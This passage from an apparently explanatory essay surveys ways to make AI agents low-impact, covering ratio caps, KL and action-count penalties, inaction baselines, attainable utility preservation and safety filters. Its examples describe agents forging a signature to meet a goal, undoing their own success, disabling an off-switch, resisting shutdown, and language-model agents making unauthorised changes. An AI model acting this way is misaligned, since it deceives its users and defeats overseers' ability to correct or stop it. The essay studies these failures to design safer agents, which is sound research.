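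When chance affects the result, the KL-minimal agent no longer keeps its largest policy ratio as low as possible. With the unreliable supplier and a floor of 0.75, it forges 21 percent of the time, 21 times as often as the base policy. An agent that minimised its largest policy ratio instead would send reminders 82 percent of the time and forge 9 percent. It would also succeed with probability 0.75, but none of its ratios would exceed 9.2. For a designer worried about rare harms, the largest ratio is therefore a better secondary cost than KL divergence, at least in this example.

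In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when the guarantee holds. He splits the designer's true goal into the part the agent is told and an unstated part, and assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well on the unstated part. If the unstated part can only lower the score, or raise it by a limited amount, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. If it can raise or lower the score without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Harms such as a wiped archive fall under the first case, because they only make the outcome worse than the stated goal suggests.

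Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, using between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations. In each game, an agent trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it and did badly on the true one. A pinball agent, for instance, trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee covered only the pinball game. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on selected demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy the theorem describes.

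MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The guarantee covers a single choice from a base distribution. If an agent applies the cap to each of many successive choices, the ratios multiply.

### How the bound grows with the length of the task

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, work out this growth for agents that act over many steps. Suppose the base policy violates a safety requirement with probability at most δ, and the new policy is never more than α times as likely as the base policy to take any action in any state. Chance events cancel in the policy ratio, so no run of T steps can become more than α^T times as likely. The new policy therefore violates the requirement with probability at most:

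δ × α^T

With δ = 0.0001 and α = 1.1, the agent can raise an action's probability from 0.50 to at most 0.55. After 50 steps, the bound on the probability of disaster is 0.0001 × 117, or about 1.2 percent. After 100 steps it is 0.0001 × 13,781, or 1.38, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the bound at 1 percent over 100 steps would require an α of about 1.047.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the agent raises the probability of every step toward the disaster as far as the cap allows. A cap on the ratio for the whole run avoids this problem. The KL-minimal agent in the signed-form task never makes a run more than nine times as likely as it is under the default policy, however many steps the run contains. An agent enforcing such a cap has to track how much of the permitted ratio it has already used.

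KL limits set per step also add up. At 0.01 nats per step, an agent reaches 1.76 nats after 176 steps. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total KL divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per token.

Cloete and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. To keep the bound useful, they shortened the task. The robot chose actions a tenth as often, and after training the base policy they cut the maximum length from 100 steps to 21. From about 10,000 runs of this shorter task, they established with very high confidence that the base policy failed with probability at most 0.009. The new policies had to reach the goal faster.

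Even with the shorter task, the bound rose to 1 at an α of about 1.25. Tests of 1,000 runs at each setting indicated that the actual failure rate stayed below about 0.025 over this range. At α = 1.12, the bound was 0.1, which made the guarantee more than ten times weaker. The average successful run at that setting was only 2.1 percent shorter than under the base policy.

Larger gains came only where the bound gave no guarantee. At α = 100, a policy trained with the cap in place took 14.3 percent fewer steps than the base policy, and the estimated limit on its failure rate was still 0.025. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and capped afterwards took 19.3 percent fewer steps, but it failed far more often, and its average path crossed the hazard. Both policies obeyed the same cap, so the difference in safety came from how they were trained, which the bound doesn't take into account.

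### What the reference policy has to guarantee

All these calculations depend on the probability of the disaster under the reference policy. With a cap of 9, the probability of an event stays below 0.001 if its base probability is 0.0001, but the probability of forgery can rise from 0.01 to 0.09. If the reference policy forged in one run out of five, a cap of 9 would not limit forgery at all.

Establishing that a rare disaster has a low starting probability takes a lot of testing. Cloete and colleagues use the rule that if N independent runs contain no violation, one can conclude that the violation probability is at most δ, with a chance of error of (1 − δ)^N. Establishing a δ of 0.0001 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 violation-free runs. With the one-in-ten-million chance of error they used for the robot, it takes about 161,000. The result applies only if the agent later works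 under the same conditions as in the tests.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the cap from the reference policy's records. The method limits the new policy's probability of each action to the cap times the reference probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To estimate the harm the resulting policy would do, it gives more weight to recorded runs that this policy would make more likely, and adds a worst-case allowance for the next run. The cap starts low and rises as long as the estimate stays within the risk the user has accepted. The expected harm then stays within that risk, apart from a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were replaced.

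In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. The cap kept the share of unusable proposals near the chosen limit, whereas without it the share soon rose above 80 percent. A moderately high limit, above 60 percent, gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These limits are far above the risk anyone would accept for a disaster. If the recorded runs contain no disaster, the estimate is just the worst-case allowance, which is roughly 9/(n + 9) for a policy with ratios up to 9 and n recorded runs. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 9,000 harmless runs. The method also assumes that the reference policy's own risk is acceptable. It controls only the average risk across the situations the agent meets, so an agent could stay within the limit and still be dangerous in a few of them.

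## What does an agent do when the cost is how far its actions are from doing nothing?

An agent penalised for acting does as little as its success floor allows. The penalty can measure how many actions it takes, how large they are or how thinly they are spread over time, and each measure leads to a different plan. None of these measures depends on the actions' effects, so the plan with the lowest penalty may be a single command with large consequences. In the signed-form task, forging takes one file edit and chasing the supplier takes three reminders, so an agent that minimises its number of actions prefers to forge.

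### Three measures of action distance

Suppose the agent's action at step t is a number a(t), with 0 for the no-op. Three costs are common:

count: the number of steps at which a(t) is not 0

absolute size: Σ |a(t)|

squares: Σ a(t)²

Control engineers use all three measures to limit effort. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014), in *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, associate absolute size with fuel use and squares with energy. They propose minimising the time a controller is active, which is the continuous-time version of the count. One of their examples is a car that shuts off its engine instead of idling.

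Action distance requires only a no-op and a scale for measuring distance from it, whereas KL divergence requires probabilities. Action distance also works when the reference policy never acts, while any policy that might act would have infinite KL divergence from that reference.

Action distance and KL divergence are nevertheless related. Suppose a reference policy chooses the no-op with probability 0.99 and each of ten other actions with probability 0.001. Always choosing one of the ten adds 6.9 nats per step and always doing nothing adds 0.01, so minimising KL divergence is nearly the same as minimising the number of actions. If the reference policy is instead normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and the agent shifts the mean to a, the divergence is a²/(2σ²), which is the squared cost up to a constant factor. Action distance therefore works like KL divergence from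 a reference policy that seldom acts, and it contains no information about which actions are usual.

In the signed-form task, a KL cost preserves the base policy's preference for reminders. A count cost favors forgery, which takes one action, over reminders, which take three. With a floor of 0.9, the policy with the lowest count cost forges with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits, taking 0.9 actions on average. Sending reminders with the same probability would take 2.7.

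The result also depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. If one tool call sent all three reminders, forgery would lose its advantage. If the agent had to open, edit, save and upload the file in four separate calls, sending reminders would have the lower cost. In the simulated office of *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), a straightforward plan took 4.52 calls per task on average and an optimised plan took 2.11, partly because some tools handle several items in one call. Squaring the size of each action instead favours many small actions. An action of size 6 has a squared cost of 36, but two actions of size 3 have a total of only 18, so an agent can lower its cost just by splitting an action into smaller ones.

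### Fourteen apples in seven days

Suppose an agent has a week to bring home 14 apples. Each day it can harvest up to six or eat up to six from its store.

If the agent takes the smallest action each day that still leaves the goal within reach, it does nothing for four days, because it can harvest 18 apples in the remaining three. On the fifth day it has to harvest 2, since it can harvest only 12 more in the last two days. It then harvests 6, the daily maximum, on each of those days. The squares add up to 76, so minimizing each day's action separately produces the highest total of any schedule that harvests exactly 14 apples and eats none.

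An agent that plans the whole week to minimise the sum of squared daily harvests picks 2 apples a day, for a total cost of 28. Raising a day's harvest from n to n + 1 adds 2n + 1 to the cost, so moving apples from busy days to quiet ones lowers the total.

If the cost is the number of active days, the agent makes three large harvests, because two cannot yield 14 apples. Any three days will do, so the schedule of the agent that put everything off is also optimal under this cost. If the cost is the absolute size of the actions, every schedule in which the agent eats nothing has the same cost, 14.

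The schedules differ most when a harvest fails. The last column of the table assumes that each day's harvest fails with probability 0.05 and that the agent reschedules after a failure.

| Schedule | Daily harvest | Active days | Sum of squares | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest action each day | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 3 | 76 | 0.86 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 2 every day | 7 | 28 | 0.95 |
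| Fewest active days, taken early | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 76 | above 0.9999 |

The first schedule falls short of a success floor of 0.9. An agent that knew the failure rate, and checked each day that a 0.9 chance was still achievable, would start a day earlier. It would harvest 2 apples on the fourth day, rest on the fifth and harvest 6 on each of the last two. Minimizing the secondary cost would leave its overall chance of success at only 0.9002, so a slightly higher failure rate than expected would put it below the floor.

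The even schedule is probably the safest for a supervisor. If harvesting damages the trees and someone notices after two days, the agent will have taken 4 apples under the even schedule, but 12 under the early one. Under the late schedule, the supervisor has nothing to observe for four days, and the agent then takes its largest actions when there is least time to correct them.

Changing the one-day rule does not solve the problem. A rule that keeps the remaining target near the middle of what the agent can still reach was also meant to prevent extreme actions, but it produces harvests of 6, 6 and 2 on the first three days. The agent has to consider the cost of later actions, which is harder to compute but removes the incentive to delay.

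An agent minimising the count cost typically acts in bursts at full strength. A survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), *Sparsity in control problems*, explains that the solutions for linear systems are "bang-off-bang", meaning that each control is fully on in one direction, fully on in the other, or off. Minimising absolute size is much easier and leads to the same solutions, provided that each control could steer the system alone and that no quantity stays constant when left alone. The number of stored apples does stay constant, which is why minimising absolute size did not determine the schedule. If a tenth of them rotted every night, an agent minimising absolute size would harvest only in the last three days, because harvesting late would require picking the fewest apples. Ballotta and colleagues also warn that a controller may end up acting often if it computes a new plan with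 few actions at every step and carries out only the first part each time.

The count cost needs a limit on the size of each action. Nagahara and colleagues show that without one, a controller can always lower its cost by acting more briefly and more forcefully, so no plan is best. Without the limit of six, the agent would pick 14 apples at once, at a cost of 1. Many software tools have no such limit, so a single command can affect a million files.

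### Small actions with large effects

Suppose an agent has to update 200 supplier records. Editing them one by one takes 200 actions, while running a script or telling a second agent to do the job takes one. If the cost is the number of actions, the agent chooses between the script and the second agent without regard to what else either might do.

The goal requires a certain amount of change in the world, so the plan with the lowest count cost is the one that produces the most change per action. A count cost therefore favours high-leverage actions, which is worse than failing to penalise them. It penalises saving a document and erasing a disk equally, whereas a KL cost would at least assign a high penalty to an unusual command.

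Costs based on the absolute or squared size of an action help only if the designer's scale reflects consequences. In the apple example it does, because an action of size 6 moves six apples. A shell command has no natural size, and its length in characters is a poor measure of its effects. If the designer assigns sizes by hand, most of the safety comes from those judgments.

Penalizing an agent for how far its actions are from doing nothing also discourages it from undoing its own changes. An agent that opens a firewall port to transfer a file is penalized for opening it and would be penalized again for closing it. If success depends only on the transfer, the agent minimizes its penalty by leaving the port open. A penalty that compared states of the world instead of actions could reward closing it.

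An agent has plenty of such leverage in ordinary office software. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Some requests concern one occurrence of a recurring meeting, and the agent might cancel the whole series. Others are to move a meeting that includes outside partners, and the agent might send them invitations nobody asked for. The models made at least one change the user hadn't authorised in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal.

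A count cost would probably prevent some of these changes. In one group of tasks, models replied to a customer as asked but also commented on a linked internal ticket. The comment adds cost without making success more likely, so a cost-minimising agent would leave it out. The cost would not help an agent choose the right target, because replying to the wrong email takes as many actions as replying to the right one.

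This cost could even make an agent more likely to guess what an ambiguous request means. The models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs where the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two had the same subject. If a question to the user counts as an action, asking first has a higher cost than guessing, and only the success floor can stop the agent from guessing.

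### What counts as doing nothing for a software agent?

The strictest definition of a no-op is making no tool call. Looking up a customer's address then has the same cost as deleting the customer's account, which seems wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared agents' runs with correct solutions on simulated airline and retail tasks. Each extra mismatch in the number of state-changing calls lowered the odds of success by 55 to 96 percent, depending on the model and task, while each extra mismatch in the number of other calls lowered them by at most 19 percent. State-changing calls made up only 14 to 18 percent of all steps. These figures measure task failure, not harm, but they suggest that a cost on actions should fall mainly on calls that change something.

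A designer might therefore treat every read-only call as a no-op, but must first decide which calls are read-only. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, classified the 128 functions of a widely used tool-calling benchmark by running each one in a simulator and comparing the state before and after. They counted a function as a read if it never changed the state, which gave 79 reads and 49 writes.

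Even this method required choices about what belongs to the state. The command `cd`, which changes the folder an agent is working in, alters only a hidden variable that the original benchmark ignores, so it looks like a no-op, but it can determine which files a later command deletes. The comparison also left out a note that the travel service stores when an agent asks for the price of a flight. If the comparison had included it, asking for a price would have counted as a write. Whether a call does nothing can also depend on the situation, since deleting a file that is already gone has no effect.

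Simulators cannot determine which writes are serious. Kovalenko and Redchych defined a destructive write as one that cannot be undone or that reaches other people. They had two humans and two language models label the functions, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. The labelers disagreed about overwriting a file, removing an empty folder and filing a support ticket. The final list contains the 24 functions that at least one labeler considered destructive.

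A designer could penalise these 24 functions more heavily but could not simply forbid them, because the correct solutions to 712 of the benchmark's 800 conversations include at least one destructive call, such as sending a message or booking a flight. Telling the model which functions are destructive is not enough either. When the researchers added such labels to the function descriptions, without an instruction to use them, none of the eight models they tested measurably changed its behaviour. The penalty would have to be part of how the agent chooses its actions.

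Reading can do harm too. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests language models on 60 short stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dragon dance can take place only if someone loads the dragon's head onto a van. If the agent first looks at a photo of the storage room, it will probably see the head still there, and then it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo lowers the chance of success from 100 to 30 percent. In the 30 stories with a harmful record, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 percent.

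Time travel is artificial, but Zhang also gives real examples, such as read receipts, which tell a sender that someone has seen a message, and laboratory tests that use up their only sample. Even without a penalty for reading, a competent planner would avoid the harmful records in the stories, because reading them makes it less likely to succeed. But it would have no such reason to avoid triggering a read receipt that affects only the sender.

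Penalizing every read can lead an agent to act without information it needs. In another group of stories, the agent needs a particular record to act well, and never reading anything lowers the average success rate from 96 to 50 percent. An agent penalized for reads would still skip them if its floor were low enough. A better rule would penalize only reads that leave a trace or use something up, but the designer would have to know which ones do. Making no calls can also be harmful, for example when an agent stops sending commands to a moving vehicle.

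### Safety filters reverse the roles

Control engineers also use distance between actions in safety filters, which sit between a controller and the machine it operates. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes them as independent of the controller. A filter checks each proposed action and changes it only if the action would be unsafe. A common version solves this problem at every step:

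minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

u_task is the action the task controller proposes, u is the action the machine carries out, and h is a safety margin that must never fall below zero, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum clearance. If γ is 0.1, each step may reduce h by at most a tenth of its current value.

The goal-bounded agent departs from doing nothing as far as success requires, while the filter departs from the task action as far as safety requires. When the two aims conflict, the agent puts its goal ahead of staying near its default, and the filter puts safety ahead of the task. As *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) notes, a known drawback of filters is that the machine can get stuck, remaining safe but never reaching its goal.

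A filter blocks only what the designer has defined as unsafe, whereas a cost on actions needs no such definition. Writing that definition is fairly easy for a drone that must avoid obstacles but much harder for an office assistant.

Filters that look only one step ahead have the same weakness as the apple harvester. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) point out that making the smallest correction at each step does not minimise the total. They trained a neural network to estimate how much correction each state would still require, and penalised actions that led to states requiring a lot. Their filter can therefore correct a command that is safe for now but would require larger corrections later. In simulated drone flights around two obstacles from 100 starting conditions, it roughly halved the average sum of squared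 corrections. The safety constraint stayed in force throughout, so an error in the network's estimates could make the flight less efficient but not less safe, provided the model of the drone was right.

Planning too short a distance ahead can also make a system less safe. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that filters which plan over a short horizon and favour minimal intervention may let a system drift into states from which no action can rescue it. The constraint above prevents this only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the constraint.

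Engineers also disagree about what minimal intervention means. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the set of states in which they leave the controller alone, which is closer to counting corrections than to summing their squared sizes. A filter that seldom intervenes may make large corrections when it does.

A designer could place a filter after a goal-bounded agent, so that the agent's plan becomes the reference. The agent would then have to include the filter in its world model, because a plan that would meet the success floor without the filter may miss it once the filter changes the agent's actions.

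## Which version of doing nothing should the world be compared with?

No version is right for every task. An agent that tries to keep the world as it found it will interfere with other people. An agent that tries to keep the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted may undo its own work. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment has no reason to clean up after itself. For a short task with a carefully defined goal, the second comparison seems best.

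### From actions to states

A penalty on changes in the state of the world gives an agent a reason to close a firewall port it has opened, which a penalty on actions does not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed such penalties and an alternative, giving the agent a limited budget of change.

The world also changes without the agent, so the designer has to decide what counts as no change. The baseline state is the state that the designer compares with the actual one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choice of baseline from the choice of a measure d of distance from it. Their agent's reward at each step is:

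task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

A goal-bounded agent would instead minimise the total of d among the policies that meet its success floor.

One simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. In one test, an agent could push a box aside or take a shorter route that pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck. Neither move allowed a return to the exact starting state, so both received the same penalty and the agent took the shorter route.

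Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages the losses. Suppose a room holds ten vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else matters. Breaking one vase puts half of the 1,024 possible arrangements out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. The penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before.

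*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced reachability with attainable utility, which is the most reward the agent could still earn under a reward function other than its own. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises the agent for raising or lowering this amount, and adds up the penalties over a set of such functions. If each of ten functions rewarded keeping a different vase intact, the penalty for breaking all ten vases would be ten times the penalty for breaking one.

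### The state at the start

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others, a behavior researchers call interference.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the sushi. A success floor would therefore not rule out interference. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers scored their behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (desired).

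With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made the behaviour worse. An agent using the simple measure of whether it could return to the baseline avoided interference, but only because it could never get back to the starting state and so always received the maximum penalty.

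In the signed-form task, a colleague might delete some old drafts while the agent waits for the supplier. An agent with this baseline would have a reason to restore them.

### The world in which the agent never acted

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. All the penalties that used this baseline came close to the best score in the sushi test.

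But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own success, which is a form of offsetting. In another test, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so every further step with an intact vase adds to the penalty. Most of the agents with this baseline took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. Most of the exceptions used measures that penalised only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these agents had no penalty to avoid.

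A goal-bounded agent could do the same. In the signed-form task, the folder would probably hold no signed form if the agent had never acted, so the agent could lower its cost by deleting the form on Saturday, after the deadline.

### Doing nothing from this step on

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing at that step, given everything it has already done. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

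Comparing only the next states would miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The agent therefore uses a model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing. It compares these two predictions, which are called inaction rollouts.

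Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five grid worlds, each with one thing the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The main design used the stepwise baseline, and the others were variations on that design.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
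|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

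The AUP penalty used random reward functions, and as few as five were enough. The designers did not have to list the harms, because pushing a crate into a corner or being shut down changes how much reward the agent can earn under most reward functions.

The off-switch result would not hold for a goal-bounded agent. In that test, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, which otherwise ends the episode early. The AUP agent passed by accepting shutdown and giving up the goal, because the penalty outweighed the reward. With a success floor of 0.9, every acceptable policy disables the switch in at least 90 percent of runs, whatever the secondary cost. Only a maximum on the secondary cost, or a rule against touching the switch, would prevent this.

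None of the five worlds tests for the main weakness of the stepwise baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate this weakness with an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is 1. With inaction rollouts, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it then stops and leaves the door open, so the vase breaks. Closing the door afterwards does not remove the penalty. If the measure also penalises gains, as AUP does, closing the door adds another 1, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break. An agent that minimises its total penalty would then leave the door open. With the inaction baseline, closing the door removes the penalty, because the vase stays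 intact, as it would have if the agent had stayed at home.

### When should an agent undo its effects?

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline, which they had found flawed in their earlier experiments. They argued that the designer can prevent harmful offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task is complete, instead of only the moment of completion. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. They considered this reasonable to expect because the designer has to describe only the task, not every possible side effect.

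They tested the inaction baseline with a reward for keeping future tasks achievable, which in predictable worlds gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent caused no interference and no side effects in the four worlds small enough to compute the reward exactly. In a larger puzzle, where the agent relied on a neural network's estimates, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. None of these worlds included a success that the agent might have an incentive to undo, so the experiments do not show whether the proposed remedy works.

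*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) tries to say when offsetting is good. An agent should undo changes that were only a means to its goal, such as opening a door, but not the consequences of reaching the goal, such as the vase being intact. A designer who has a causal graph of the task can identify these consequences as whatever follows from the goal state. This works only if the task has a definite goal state and someone supplies the graph.

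They raise three objections to rewarding every completed state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harms in those states. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

The third objection seems weaker for a goal-bounded agent. Suppose success means that the signed form is still in the folder a month later. Once the form is in the folder, it will normally stay there without the agent, so switching the agent off does not lower the probability of success. The first objection is also weaker in one respect, because the agent gains nothing by pushing that probability above the floor. But it would still accept any side effect it could not avoid while meeting the floor.

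Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest in *Low-impact agency* that the age of a change also matters. An agent should close a door it opened a minute ago, but undoing a change from last year could harm people who have since made plans around it. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing over that period. It would then have a reason to undo recent changes but not old ones. The agent could still undo its own success within the period, and the comparison would miss any harm that appears later.

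Another possible repair is to change the rollout. Lindner and colleagues object that inaction rollouts evaluate an action as if the agent could never follow it up, so an agent considering a jump cannot count on landing properly. They suggest predicting what the agent will do next, so that an agent that planned to close the door would avoid the penalty for opening it. All of these proposals still need a safe no-op, which some agents, such as a car on a highway, don't have.

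### When every action changes everything

Both inaction baselines work poorly in chaotic environments, where a small action can change almost everything that happens later. Lindner and colleagues point out that any action there takes the world far from the baseline. A heavy penalty therefore makes the agent do nothing, which they call an inaction incentive. A penalty light enough to let the agent act may no longer prevent real harm, because it does not distinguish harm from chaotic change. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since the agent foresees more of the changes it will cause.

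A success floor stops the agent from doing nothing when that would fail, but it does not help the agent choose between plans that meet the floor. If sending a reminder and forging a signature both alter next month's weather, and differences in the weather make up most of the measured divergence, the two plans score about the same.

Using coarser features, such as average temperatures, removes some of the noise, but the designer still has to choose features that people care about. Naiff and Goel recall an argument that if impact is measured by displaced mass, a tiny shift in the planets' orbits counts as a larger impact than killing every human.

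Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea from earlier work. Sending an email may change whether it rains on a given day next year, but it hardly changes the probability of rain as far as anyone can predict it. They knew of no method that had implemented this comparison.

Comparing probabilities can miss harm that the agent causes. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who knocks over a vase in 10 percent of runs. If an agent stopped the visitor every time but broke the vase itself in 10 percent of runs, the probability of a broken vase would not change. They would rather compare each run with what would have happened in that same run, but they see no clear way to do so outside a simulator. In a chaotic world, that comparison would also bring back the inaction incentive.

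Some evidence suggests that attainable utility is less sensitive to chaos than the state itself. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four tasks in worlds derived from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which small disturbances can spread widely. With a penalty based on a single random reward function, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This may be because many cells can change without affecting how well the agent could pursue another goal.

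### Putting the task first

Most of these agents maximise a weighted sum of task reward and penalty, and finding a good weight is hard. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer who does not know the side effects in advance has no such measure. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, any weight above 1 stopped the agent from ending the episode by walking to its goal. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

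Ranking the two aims avoids this search. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that treat task and impact as separate quantities. They choose actions by rules derived from lexicographic ordering, in which a lower-ranked aim matters only among options that are equally good on the higher-ranked one. If the task has a threshold, all options above it count as equally good on the task. This is close to the goal-bounded agent's problem.

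Their impact measure is potential-based, which means that the penalty at each step is the change in a quantity that depends only on the state. If that quantity is distance from the baseline, the intermediate changes cancel and only the final distance counts. An agent could then open a door and close it again with no net penalty.

Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy estimates cause problems for agents that choose actions by such rules. A threshold could have this effect. Suppose it is 0.90 and the agent estimates that a low-impact plan succeeds with probability 0.901. If the estimate drops to 0.899, the plan is no longer acceptable, and the agent may switch to one with far more impact. With a weighted sum, such a small error would change the choice only if the plans were nearly tied.

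Thresholds also make learning harder. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the usual thresholded version of it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. What is acceptable in one state can depend on what happens in others. Suppose an agent is equally likely to reach a state where it can succeed for certain or one where it can succeed at most 80 percent of the time. If it applies a floor of 90 percent separately in each state, it may settle for 90 percent in the first and reach 80 percent in the second. Its overall success rate is then 85 percent, although it could have reached 90 percent by always succeeding in the first state.

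*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) replaces the threshold with a slack, the amount of task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. The slack is relative to the best the agent can do. If the best achievable success rate is 0.99, a slack of 0.09 is the same as a floor of 0.90. If the best is 0.60, the same slack permits 0.51, but no policy can meet the 0.90 floor.

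The agent learns from human feedback or exploration which actions have side effects and how bad they are, rather than comparing the world with a baseline state. It then plans the task twice, once normally and once with the harmful actions disabled. The difference in expected reward is the smallest slack that lets it avoid all known side effects. If no plan remains after disabling those actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to set the slack.

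They tested this in two simulated tasks, pushing a box without dirtying a rug and driving without splashing pedestrians. The calculated slack was typically within 15 percent of the expected cost of the task. When they raised the permitted slack from 40 to 100 percent of the calculated value, side effects tended to fall and the task took only slightly longer or cost slightly more. They also tried a weighted sum, using what the agent had learned by asking a human random questions. The weighted sum did poorly however many questions the agent asked, while the slack method greatly reduced side effects with 500 questions. The comparison is rough because they had to adapt the weighted method to their setting.

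They also note that their agent will use all of its slack even if using the last of it prevents very little harm. A goal-bounded agent likewise gives up any success above its floor for even a tiny reduction in impact.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents. Several weaker overseers score each proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human, and the penalty is the total difference between the scores. The weight on the penalty rises after each observed violation and falls slowly otherwise. On modified software-engineering tasks, the method restrained a deliberately misaligned agent that was stronger than its overseers. In text-based games, it substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving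 reward. Violation rates in both came close to the chosen targets. But the method reaches those targets by falling back on the default when necessary, which an agent with a fixed success floor could not always do.

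## What changes when the reference is learned from people?

An agent with an imitation anchor stays near a model of what people do. This gives it a usable default where doing nothing is dangerous, as on a motorway. In games and simulated traffic, such anchors have made agents behave much more like people with little loss in task performance. But the model can be wrong about people, especially in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and an agent can exploit its errors.

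### How an imitation anchor works

Designers start with demonstrations, which are records of situations and the actions people took in them. They usually turn these into a policy τ, called a clone, through behavioural cloning, which adjusts τ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log τ(a|s) over the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a.

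A designer can add the demonstrations to an agent's training in two ways:

cloning loss: task loss + β × average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations

KL to a clone: task loss + β × average KL divergence between π and τ over the situations the agent visits

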